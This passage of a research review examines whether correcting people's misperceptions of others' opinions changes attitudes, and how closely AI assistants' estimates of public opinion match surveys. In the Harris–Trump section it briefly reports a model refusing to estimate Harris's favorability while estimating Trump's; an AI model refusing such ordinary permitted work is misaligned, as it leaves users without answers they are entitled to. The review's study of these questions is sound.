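Without competing information, the correction worked as well as in earlier studies. One paragraph casting doubt on polls cancelled nearly all of its effect. Contrary evidence cancelled about two-thirds of it, and the remaining effect was of borderline statistical significance for undemocratic practices and not significant for violence. The published version, *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (2023), concludes that corrections have no effect when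 there is competing information. The results support a slightly weaker claim, that most of the effect disappears.

Druckman asked participants what they thought the other party believed before giving them the correction, but did not ask again afterward. The results therefore can't show whether the paragraph about polls made people reject the true figures, or whether they accepted the figures but no longer thought them a good reason to change their own views. If the only aim is to inform people better, only rejecting the figures would count as a failure.

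### Beliefs that change while attitudes stay put

Dias and colleagues are the most sceptical about corrections. They first combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and concluded that the evidence that corrections work was weak. They then ran three experiments, with 2,846 participants, in which they tried to change people's beliefs about the other party's make-up, its policy views and its support for undemocratic practices. These attempts had no consistent effect on animosity or on support for violence or undemocratic practices.

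According to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds*, people who saw the true figures on undemocratic practices changed their view of the other party but not their own support for such practices. The researchers also gave some participants false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought. These participants believed the false figures too, but became no more hostile or supportive of violence. Making these beliefs more or less accurate may therefore have little effect on people's attitudes. But it is still worrying that people accepted the false figures so readily, because it suggests that a confident wrong answer can distort a belief as easily as a right one can correct it.

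Dias and colleagues also argue that a correction's effect would probably disappear within a month, because people's answers change so much from one survey to the next. But in the violence experiments the effect lasted a month, which is evidence against this as a general rule.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about which attitude should change. Voelkel and colleagues say a correction should be expected to affect only views related to its content. The chatbot's quiz, for example, was about policy, and it reduced dislike of the other party but had no clear effect on support for undemocratic practices. Across the 25 treatments, success in reducing dislike of the other party was almost uncorrelated with success in reducing support for violence (−0.02) and only weakly correlated with success in reducing support for undemocratic practices (0.25). Forecasts by 149 academics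 and practitioners had implied correlations of about 0.5. A study that measures an attitude unrelated to the correction may well find no effect, and a review that pools such studies will understate how much corrections change the views related to their content.

This reply does not explain the sceptics' strongest result. Dias and colleagues corrected beliefs about undemocratic practices and measured support for those practices, so the correction matched the outcome, but they still found no effect.

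Sample size might explain some of that. Suppose that each of their three experiments had about 950 participants, half of whom saw a correction, and that answers varied as much as they did in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 3 points either way. An effect as small as the video's 2.2 points would usually go undetected. But an effect of 5.8 points, like that of the best correction, would almost certainly show up, so small samples can't easily explain the absence of an effect that large.

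The way researchers present a correction may also matter. Both Mernyk and colleagues and Druckman showed participants the true figures beside their own guesses and asked for their views immediately afterwards. This makes the mistake hard to overlook, but it also makes it easy to guess what the researchers hope to find, and some participants may answer accordingly. That is less likely to explain an effect a month later, and it poorly explains why women in Riyadh turned up to work at a mall.

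Supporters of corrections also reply that nobody should expect a few minutes online to change a person permanently. Voelkel and colleagues say they wanted to find out which kinds of message work, so that schools, journalists or social media companies could use them repeatedly. Beyond Conflict's *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (2025) is a guide for people who want to run such corrections themselves.

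Repetition has not helped much so far. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combines 77 treatments from 25 studies, including corrections. On average, the treatments improved feelings towards the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three-quarters of the improvement had gone after a week and almost all of it after two. The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, they gave several treatments at once to some of the 3,500 participants. In the other, which had more than 5,000 participants, they repeated treatments over time. Neither approach made the effects much larger or longer-lasting. Both experiments were about dislike of the other party, so they don't show whether repeated corrections could keep down support for violence or undemocratic practices, or help people to remember the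 true figure.

The experiments give good reason to think that telling people the true figure makes their beliefs more accurate, at least for a while. The evidence that it changes political attitudes lastingly is much weaker. Behaviour changed most in Saudi Arabia, where people already wanted to act and were wrong about whether those around them would object. In the climate survey, most people also say they would pay and underestimate how many others would, but they would still have to give up 1% of their income after learning the true figure.

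### When a true figure does harm

These corrections are mostly good news, because people tend to think worse of others than they should. Hardly any of Druckman's participants had guessed too low. But the state legislators were too optimistic about their own party's voters. They put those voters' support for undemocratic practices at 19, when the public's average was 26. Correcting them accurately would mean telling them that such practices are more popular among their own voters than they had assumed, and it isn't clear that this would be desirable.

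For some attitudes, the truth is also close to what people fear. The legislators overestimated the other party's dislike of their side by only about 5 points, so one who asked for the real figure would find the dislike nearly as strong as he had imagined.

Telling people the average can also worsen the behaviour of those who were doing better than average. In a field experiment that the psychologist Wesley Schultz and colleagues published in 2007, Californian households learned how much electricity they used compared with their neighbours. Those using more than average cut back, but those using less increased their use. Adding a smiling face to the message, to show approval of low use, largely prevented the increase. Correcting beliefs about other people's opinions could have a similar effect. Someone who believes that 90% of people would pay for climate action may feel less obliged to pay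 after learning that the true figure is 69%.

One reassuring correction in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge reduced people's dislike of the other party but increased their support for undemocratic practices. It asked participants whether their opponents would accept something terrible, such as many COVID-19 deaths, if it improved their chances at the next election, then told them that the average opponent would not. Three other treatments that were not corrections also increased support for undemocratic practices. Voelkel and colleagues found that the increases came from different political groups in different cases, so there is probably no single explanation.

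Which figures people are told can matter as much as whether the figures are true. Druckman used surveys showing that the average member of the other party gives little support to undemocratic practices. He also used accurate evidence to the contrary, from a study in which more than 95% of the other party's supporters would still vote for a candidate who had taken an anti-democratic position. These findings can both be true, because people may dislike what a politician does and vote for him anyway. People will think well of the other party if they hear only the first finding, but will think it a threat to democracy if they hear only the second.

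## Where does an assistant's picture of public opinion come from?

Assistants get their picture of public opinion from their training text and from web pages. Some of this material reports polls, but a lot of it comes from people who chose to write.

### Who wrote the training text

The training text includes social media and forum posts, but most people hardly ever post about politics. *Politics on Twitter* (Bestvater, Shah and colleagues, 2022) covers nearly a million posts that 942 American adults made between May 2020 and May 2021. The users came from a randomly recruited Pew Research Center panel, so they included people who rarely post. A third of the posts were political, and a quarter of the users wrote 99% of those. The median user posted about politics three times that year, which included a presidential election. In an earlier Pew analysis, reported by Courthouse News, 6% of users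 wrote 73% of the posts about national politics.

Only about a quarter of American adults used Twitter, so roughly 6% of adults wrote almost all the political tweets posted by American adults.

When a small group of people writes most of the posts on a subject, it distorts the picture of public opinion only if its members' views differ from everyone else's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 690 out of 1,000 people would pay for climate action. Fifty of the 1,000 write 100 posts each, and the other 950 write one each. If only 20 of the 50 prolific writers would pay, people who would pay make up 69% of the population but write only 45% of the posts.

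So it matters how prolific writers differ from other people. Bestvater and colleagues compared Twitter users who had posted about politics more than ten times in the year with those who had posted about it less. The two groups were similar in party and education, but 46% of the frequent posters had given money to a campaign or cause, compared with 21% of the others. The frequent posters were also more likely to volunteer for a campaign and to discuss politics every week. A model trained on such posts will probably make people seem more interested in politics than they are. It might also pick up a Democratic lean, since Democrats wrote at least 70% of the political posts. That was mostly because Twitter had more Democratic users, and other sites may lean the other way.

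Human readers are bad at allowing for this. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked 295 Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over an 18-month period. The average guess was 38%, and the true figure was 3.1%. Participants were much closer on how much those accounts wrote, guessing 38% of everything on Reddit, toxic or not, when the true share was a third.

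The size of the error depends on what counts as toxic. The 3.1% is the share of accounts that posted comments which, according to a computer program, nine in ten people would find severely toxic. If the threshold is lowered to five in ten, the share rises to 33%. In three surveys with 1,090 participants in total, people overestimated this share too, but by much less.

A language model could easily make the same mistake, because an account with a thousand posts can add a thousand times as many posts to its training data as an account with one. Developers can filter the text or change the mix, so the proportions in the training data may differ from those on the internet, but outsiders often can't check.

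The training text also contains published polls, which have the opposite effect. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The survey data came out in March 2023, and the model's training text ran until October 2023. Gong and colleagues accept that the text may have included summaries of the results, though they doubt that it included results for each of the small demographic groups they studied. Any such overlap would make it harder to test whether the model can predict opinions it hasn't seen, but it would help a user who just wants the right figure.

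Polls only help with questions that somebody has asked and published results for, and those results go out of date. Polls may also influence some kinds of answer more than others. A request for a percentage resembles a poll report, so the model may draw on poll reports to answer it. If a user asks the model to speak as a Republican, the request resembles an online post or an interview, and the answer may reflect the views of people who post or give interviews.

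### Post-training narrows the answers

A model that has only learned from text can continue a political argument on either side. Post-training makes it more consistent. Developers typically train it to imitate examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Users want consistency when they ask for the capital of France. But people answer survey questions differently and none of their answers is the correct one, so a model that always gives the same answer no longer reflects the range of opinion.

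Researchers noticed early on that training models to suit human preferences might affect the opinions they express. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the American public's survey answers with those of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four had learned only from internet text, and the others had been trained further to suit human preferences. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), that study found that some of the models trained with human feedback tended to lean left.

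Suchecki and Florès also cite two 2024 studies of how much a model's answers vary. Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly reduced the variety of a model's output, compared with training by imitation alone. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 several nuanced social science questions, and its answers barely varied. These results show what post-training can do, but they may not describe today's assistants, because the models are old and developers have since changed their methods.

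An assistant can describe public opinion accurately even if its answers are less varied. It could reply "about 70% agree and 30% disagree" every time, and that answer would describe a divided public quite well. The loss of variety does more harm when the assistant answers as a member of the public.

### What web search adds

With web search, an assistant can find a poll published after its training ended, but it can also find a newspaper column or an angry forum thread. It is hard to say how often it finds each, because researchers have mostly counted assistants' citations in answers to other kinds of questions.

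An assistant can link to a real poll and still misread it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six models cited at least one web page in 85% to 98% of their answers to questions about the news. The models that cited most were not the most accurate. GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

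The sites that AI assistants cite vary a great deal. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that OpenAI's search models, when asked to check political claims, mostly cited fact-checking sites, followed by news outlets and government websites. Those are fairly careful sources, but *ShareChat* (2025), which analyses real conversations, found that xAI's assistant Grok cited X, formerly Twitter, 40,624 times and Wikipedia, its second most cited source, 12,507 times. Perplexity, an assistant built around search, cited Wikipedia most and Reddit second. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of how companies' websites come to appear in AI answers, 13% of Gemini's citations went to Reddit, while 64% of ChatGPT's went to the companies' own sites.

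An assistant that searches X or Reddit to find out what people think will mostly find posts by the minority of users who post the most, even if its developers carefully balanced its training text. The citation counts don't show that this happens often, since Grok may cite X for a politician's statement or for breaking news. News outlets are a mixed source because they publish polls but also favour stories about unusual behaviour.

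AI wrote some of the pages that assistants cite. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the sources that four assistants cited in answers about politics, and found that AI had generated 6.5% of Microsoft Copilot's, 1.8% of Gemini's, 1.4% of ChatGPT's and 1.1% of Perplexity's. These shares are small, but such pages could make a model's guess look like evidence. If an AI-written article states that most voters oppose a policy, an assistant may repeat the claim and link to the article, even if no one ever surveyed voters.

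### Stating percentages and choosing an answer

The same model can give two different pictures of a group, depending on how the user asks. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested this in *Speak vs. Know* with the World Values Survey, which asks people in 66 countries and regions about subjects such as family and religion. They used three freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

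The researchers first asked each model to estimate directly the percentage of people in a country who would choose each option. They then asked it to choose one option as a typical respondent from that country would. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word before it writes one, so the researchers could see how likely it was to choose A, B, C or D. In an example they invented to show the format, a model asked how important family is in life might choose "rather important" with a probability of 65%, but estimate that "very important" is the most common answer, at 40%.

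This kind of mismatch was common. On 37% of the questions, the most likely answer in the direct estimate differed from the answer the model was most likely to choose. A wider test used six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three other sets of questions, including one about which books people would read. In that test, the two answers differed about 28% of the time.

Direct estimates matched people's answers better than the probabilities of choosing each answer did. Liu and colleagues scored each set of percentages from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match and misplaced percentages lower the score more the further they are from where they belong on the scale of options. Direct estimates scored between 0.84 and 0.88, and the probabilities scored between 0.77 and 0.80. The two were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer, so the direct estimates did better because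 of how they spread the percentages across the options.

Liu and colleagues measured this spread with normalized entropy. For a question with n options, where p is the share choosing each option, it is

H = −Σ p log p / log n

H is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are split evenly. The table shows the averages from the wider test. For each average, the last column gives the split on a yes-or-no question that would have the same entropy.

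| Source of the answers | Average entropy | Equivalent yes-or-no split |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.75 | 78% to 22% |
| Direct estimates | 0.85 | 72% to 28% |
| Choosing an answer | 0.32 | 94% to 6% |

Models slightly overstate the spread of opinion when they estimate it directly, but the answers they choose themselves understate it far more. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern by a different method. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 84 political questions as a member of each of 20 demographic groups, 20 times per question, and compared these answers with its direct estimates. The direct estimates were closer to the real survey in 77% of cases. They overstated the spread of opinion a little, and the role-played answers understated it by about ten times as much.

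Part of the concentration comes from asking the model how a typical member of a group would answer. If 78% of the group says yes, a perfectly informed model would choose yes every time. That choice would be right, but the user would learn nothing about the other 22%. Liu and colleagues call the model's direct estimate its "knowledge" and its chosen answer its "behavior", but the estimate is also something the model writes on request, and it can be wrong.

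An estimate that spreads answers too evenly can also look better than it is. When the prompt named no country, OLMo gave one set of percentages for the whole survey. These matched only one country more closely than Mongolia, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread unusually evenly. OLMo's percentages scored 0.888 for Mongolia, but giving every option the same percentage would have scored 0.863. For the United States, the equivalent scores were 0.892 and 0.800, so the model's estimates contained a good deal of information there.

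An assistant that states figures will therefore tend to make opinion look more divided than it is. Where a large majority agrees, it will probably understate the size of that majority, as people already do with support for climate action.

An assistant that speaks as a member of a group has the opposite fault. On a question that splits the group 78 to 22, it might give the majority's answer 94 times in 100, and a user who asks a few times will probably never hear the minority's answer. Dias and colleagues found that partisans already underestimate how much opinion varies within each party, and an assistant speaking this way would seem to confirm that impression. It may also give an answer that it would not rank first if asked for percentages.

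### Simulated people who like politics

If a model's picture of the public comes from people who post about politics, the people it simulates should be unusually interested in politics. Suchecki and Florès provide a way to check this. They created a persona for each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. The prompt gave the person's country, nine background facts, such as age and education, and their answers on 21 personal values, such as how much they care about nature. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 15 of the survey's other questions as each persona. The researchers could then compare every simulated answer with the real person's.

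One question was how interested the person is in politics. The shares for "very interested" are what remains after the other answers.

| Interest in politics | Real people (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 11.7 | 15.1 | 3.8 |
| Quite | 33.2 | 79.7 | 88.6 |
| Hardly or not at all | 55.1 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Most real respondents had little or no interest in politics, but almost no simulated respondents were that uninterested. One in five real respondents was "not at all interested", compared with about one in a thousand simulated respondents. The simulated respondents were also more confident that they could take part in politics and influence it. One would expect these differences if the models had learned about the public from its most talkative members.

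The other results fit that explanation less well. People who often post about politics should call themselves very interested in it, but GPT-5-mini's personas gave that answer less often than real people did. Nearly all the personas chose the milder "quite interested".

Concentration can turn a fairly small error into this result. Among the real people, "hardly interested" was the most common answer at 35.0%, just ahead of "quite interested" at 33.2%. A model that slightly overestimated people's interest would put "quite interested" first. If it then chose the most likely answer for each persona, that slight overestimate would become an enormous majority. The 5.2% and 7.6% therefore do not show that either model would give such low figures if a user asked how many people lack interest in politics.

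Answers to other questions also suggest that the online skew is not the only cause. GPT-5-mini's personas rated other people as fairer and more helpful than the real respondents did, by about one standard deviation, a larger shift than the 0.64 for interest in politics. Training on posts from Reddit's most prolific accounts seems unlikely to produce such a favorable view of people. Both models' personas were also more worried about climate change and less keen on teaching children obedience than the respondents were. Suchecki and Florès point out that this pattern fits earlier evidence that models give socially desirable answers when they appear to be taking a test. Post-training could encourage such answers because it rewards the ones people like.

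The two models did not always err in the same direction. GPT-5-mini's personas were more trusting than the real people and more positive about whether immigrants make the country a better place to live, while Gemini's were less trusting and more negative about immigrants' effect. On life satisfaction, both were almost exactly right on average. A single bias that every model learns from internet text would not produce this pattern, though the two companies may have trained their models on quite different text.

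The prompt may also have contributed. It had the model role-play "as a consumer", was always in English and always listed the options in the same order. It also put the 21 values last, just before the question, and the models relied on them heavily. For example, in answers about personal responsibility for climate change, how much the persona cared about nature accounted for over half of the variation that the researchers could predict from the profile. For real people it accounted for a quarter, and their country mattered more.

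Simulated answers depended on the profile much more than real answers did. Among real people, the profile explained 19% of the variation in answers. Among simulated people, the variation linked to the profile equaled 62% of the total human variation for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. That could make groups look further apart than they are. GPT-5-mini also gave similar answers when it responded three times for the same persona, and these varied only about an eighth as much as the answers of real people with similar profiles.

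Suchecki and Florès measured the models' answers but not what caused them, and they warn that earlier findings about post-training do not show that it caused the narrow answers here. To separate the causes, researchers could ask a model the same questions before and after post-training. They could also ask it directly what percentage of Europeans have little or no interest in politics. An answer near 55% would suggest that the model learned the right figure from its training text and that the error came from the role-play.

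## When asked for a figure, how close do assistants come to surveys?

On American political questions, a small 2024 model's estimates differed from survey results by roughly nine percentage points on average. Models have done much worse on questions about a politician who had just become a presidential candidate, and they are less accurate about other countries than about the United States.

Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who sent questions straight to a model, without web search, and asked only for numbers. These tests measure what a model has learned about public opinion but not how well an assistant finds and reads a poll, which may matter more for questions about last month's news.

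### American political opinions

Gong and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o-mini's direct estimates were usually more accurate than its role-played answers, also measured the size of the errors. Their 1,680 comparisons with the Cooperative Election Study covered 84 questions, on topics from abortion and guns to the war in Ukraine, for each of 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology (conservative white women, for example).

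The researchers measured closeness with the earth mover's distance. If the respondents stood in a row, grouped by answer, the distance would depend on how many people had to move, and how far, to turn the estimate into the survey result. It is 0 if nobody has to move and 1 if everybody has to move from one end of the row to the other. Here is an invented example with two estimates of the same survey result.

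| Answer | Survey (%) | Estimate A (%) | Estimate B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Somewhat support | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Somewhat oppose | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Strongly oppose | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Both estimates put 10% of people in the wrong place. In estimate A they need to move only one of the three steps, so the distance is 0.10 × 1/3, or about 0.03. In estimate B they have to move all three steps, and the distance is 0.10. For k answers in order, the general formula is

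D = Σ |F − G| / (k − 1)

where F and G are the running totals of the survey and the estimate, and the sum covers every answer except the last. For estimate B the running totals differ by 0.10 at each of the first three answers, which gives 0.30 / 3 = 0.10.

On a yes-or-no question, the distance is the error in the percentage, so an estimate of 60% for a true figure of 69% scores 0.09. GPT-4o-mini's direct estimates averaged 0.090, and its role-played answers scored about 0.2. Some of the direct estimates were very poor, and the worst scored 0.396, equivalent to an error of about 40 points on a yes-or-no question.

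An average error of nine points would help users only if their own guesses would have been further off. People's guesses about climate action and about political opponents are often 20 or 30 points out, but people may be unusually inaccurate on those subjects. A fair comparison would require people to guess the answers to the same 84 questions.

The errors were partly predictable. Gong and colleagues built a statistical model that used only the wording of a question and the group it was about. The model explained about half of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's errors on questions they had not used to build it. A developer could use a similar model to warn users when a figure is likely to be inaccurate.

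GPT-4o-mini is too old and too small to represent current assistants. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They described a respondent's age, education, politics and other characteristics, asked how likely that person was to give each answer, and pooled the results for about a hundred respondents per question. A user would probably ask about the whole public at once, which they did not do.

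The pooled answers were close to the survey. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Haiku scored 0.011 and Sonnet 0.017. The researchers describe scores in this range as essentially matching the human answers, but moderate errors also produce low scores. On a yes-or-no question, estimating 56% when the true figure is 44% would score about 0.010. These results are good, but they do not show that the newer models are more accurate than GPT-4o-mini was.

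### Climate opinions by role-play

*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows which groups a model tends to get wrong. It used persona prompting, in which six models answered 20 climate questions as each of 978 people from a nationally representative survey of December 2024, so the results don't show how accurate a stated percentage would be. The models, tested from September to November 2025, were GPT-5, GPT-4o and four small models that anyone can download.

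The models' answers varied 28% less than the real ones. The models generally overestimated concern about the climate in groups that worry less and underestimated it in groups that worry more. The exception was very conservative people, whose concern the models also tended to underestimate.

Some errors appeared only when the researchers looked at race and gender together. The models estimated that women were more concerned about the climate than men among white, Hispanic and black respondents. That was right for the first two groups, but black men in the survey were slightly more concerned than black women. The survey had only 105 black respondents, so the size of this error is uncertain. GPT-5 also underestimated conservatives' concern relative to moderates', while Llama 3 overestimated it.

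### Harris and Trump in 2024

Public opinion of politicians can change within weeks, which makes it a harder test. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) analysed answers that researchers had collected from several models almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Each model had to predict what percentage of voters would say in an exit poll that they had a favorable or unfavorable opinion of a candidate.

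All nine model versions that gave usable figures overestimated Kamala Harris's favorability on average. The median prediction was about 60% favorable, 10 to 15 points above the average of the five polls the researchers used for comparison. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo averaged well over 80%. Some single answers were much more reasonable. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable. For Donald Trump, the errors were smaller and went in both directions.

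These figures give only a rough comparison. The models were asked to predict what voters would say after the election, but the polls ran between July and October, and three of them surveyed all adults. A model might also have predicted that Harris would become more popular by election day. The polls' results differed too. ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac both polled from 23 to 27 August, and the models' figures for Trump were higher than one poll's and lower than the other's. The paper describes the five polls both as "curated" and as a random sample, and a different five might have given somewhat different errors. These problems could not plausibly explain an estimate above 80% for Harris.

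Parikh and colleagues also had to leave out the models that refused to answer or gave no clear percentages. Claude 3 Haiku made a prediction for Trump but refused to make one for Harris. If cautious models were more likely to refuse, the remaining ones may have been unusually likely to give a confident wrong answer.

Some of the nine versions could search the web, but they were not consistently more accurate about Harris than the others, even though recent polls were easy to find. They changed their answers more often, but the answers stayed too high. These were 2024 models with a search tool added by researchers. Assistants now run their own searches and read the pages they find. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of them, so it is unknown how often they give the right polling figure.

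One explanation for the difference between the candidates is that models were trained on a decade of text about Trump as a presidential candidate and very little about Harris as one. If that is right, the same problem could recur with any person or policy that becomes prominent after a model's training ends.

### Votes on Reddit and Weibo

Mao, Tao and Wang's *MindVote* tested models on polls that social media users had created. The researchers collected 1,959 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, on subjects from video games to immigration, and added a machine translation of each. In one Reddit poll from April 2025, 6,567 people said how threatened they felt by AI replacing their job. The researchers told each model which platform a poll came from, described the platform's users and asked it to predict the votes.

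The main score is 1 minus the earth mover's distance, so higher is better.

| Source of the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| The same percentage for every answer | 0.701 |
| GPT-4o | 0.880 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.891 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.891 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.892 |
| A random sample of the real votes | 0.972 |

The best model's score was about 70% of the way from that of an uninformed guess to the highest one could expect. But it named the most popular answer in only 58% of polls, compared with 31% for random guessing. A model can score well by placing most people near the right answer and still be wrong about which view is most common, and the most common view may be the one thing a user remembers.

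These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the votes came from people who happened to see a poll and chose to answer it, not from a survey of the public. A model that predicts the votes well has learned what Reddit and Weibo users think, which might even make it worse at describing everyone else. Mao and colleagues found a related trade-off in three models that other researchers had trained further on survey results. All three predicted the social media votes less well than their standard versions did. The further-trained version of Llama 3, for example, scored 0.805, compared with 0.844 for the standard version.

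### Other countries

The most recent test, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), covers 40 countries. The researchers asked four models, released in 2026 or shortly before, what percentage of people in each country would give each answer to ten World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as national pride and what children should learn at home. They combined the answers into a position on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality.

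The table shows the average distance between the models' positions and each country's latest survey. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. For the 36 countries whose values had clearly moved, the table also shows how often the model's answer matched the latest survey better than any earlier one.

| Model | Average distance from latest survey | Latest survey is the best match (% of countries) | Average lag (years) |
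|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | about 57 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 36 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 42 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | about 57 | 4.7 |

The models clearly had some information about individual countries, because their answers were closer to the surveys when the prompt named one. The average error then ranged from 0.09 units for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when no country was named. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors. Scarce training text doesn't obviously explain these errors, because there is a great deal of text online in most of these countries' languages.

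The lag is the number of years between a country's latest survey and the survey that best matched the model's answer. Some of it may be an artefact, because the best match can be earlier than the latest survey but never later, so even random errors would produce a lag. But the models also underestimated change when the prompt named the year. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model estimate captured only 45% to 68% of the movement. Someone who asks how much a country's values have changed since 2000 may therefore get an underestimate.

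Chen and colleagues also found larger errors when they repeated their test with 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries. The two Claude models had error scores of 0.046 and 0.037, compared with 0.011 and 0.017 for the American questions. The international questions often had longer answer scales, so the gap doesn't come entirely from the models knowing less about other countries.

### Everyday social norms

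People also have opinions about ordinary behaviour, such as whether it is acceptable to laugh at a job interview. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans each rate 50 of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked four models to estimate the average ratings.

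The reported mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses in either direction, was 0.68 for GPT-4.5, 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's were, and the other three models were more accurate than at least 98% of participants.

The participants gave their own opinions, while the models had to predict the average, so this result does not show that the models understand American norms better than nearly all Americans. Someone who disapproves of kissing at the movies may know that other people don't mind. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of appropriateness is partly a report of what society accepts, but they agree that a better test would give people and models the same task.

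Models are less accurate about norms outside the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against ratings of 150 scenarios from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. GPT-5's average error was 17% of the rating scale's width, compared with 9% in the American study. The two studies used different scenarios and samples, so the countries may account for only part of the difference.

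All four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, the correlation across societies between the models' estimates and the real ratings was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A user who asks whether people in another country would mind a behaviour may therefore get an answer only slightly adapted to that country.

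Asking in the local language helped a little, but it did not help the models distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire and given different ratings. Most participants in the 90 societies were students, who may not represent their countries well. That doesn't explain the poor results, because GPT-5's estimates matched the students' ratings hardly any better when the researchers asked it specifically about university students.

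### Which subjects and groups come out best?

Models seem to do best on subjects where people openly discuss how groups differ. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models to predict how a person from each of 13 countries would answer 101 questions. Naming the country helped most on religion, gender roles and work. Answers about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult to predict. The models gave single answers, not percentages, but tests of predicted percentages show a similar pattern. GPT-4o-mini appeared to do better than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender. In the study of 90 societies, models were fairly good at predicting where people object to kissing and flirting, but poor at predicting where they object to talking or reading a newspaper.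 Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about differences over vulgar behaviour.

The results for groups are less consistent. GPT-4o-mini was about equally accurate for men and women, and for white and non-white Americans. Its errors were slightly larger for conservatives than for moderates, by the equivalent of about 1.5 points on a yes-or-no question. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict the answers of groups of people, found that models did worst on religious and ideological groups. The best model scored 40.8 out of 100, which the researchers call modest.

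The models often err in a consistent direction, but that direction varies by subject. They did not consistently underestimate Trump, so their overestimates for Harris may not reflect a left-wing bias. In the 40-country test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-Plus placed countries too far towards self-expression, while Gemini 3.6 Flash showed no such bias. Outdated information does not explain this error, because most countries had been moving towards self-expression and older data would place them too low. On the other dimension, GPT, Claude and Gemini rated countries as slightly too traditional, which is the error outdated information would produce, while Qwen rated them as too secular.

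Models also tend to make people seem stricter than they are. All four models in the study of 90 societies rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than the participants did. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 on how people react when someone breaks a norm. The models predicted more punishment and less restraint than people reported. An assistant with this bias could make a user worry too much about other people's disapproval, as the Saudi husbands did.

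Different companies' models often make the same mistakes. In the American study of norms, all four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. A user who checks one assistant's figure by asking another may therefore get the same error from both.

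## Do assistants exaggerate the differences between groups?

When language models role-play American voters, they usually make Democrats and Republicans disagree more than real ones do. In one of the most recent tests, the simulated parties were 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as the real ones. There is less evidence on what happens when a user asks a model where each party stands, and most of it concerns old models. On some other subjects, such as everyday norms in different countries, models make groups look too similar.

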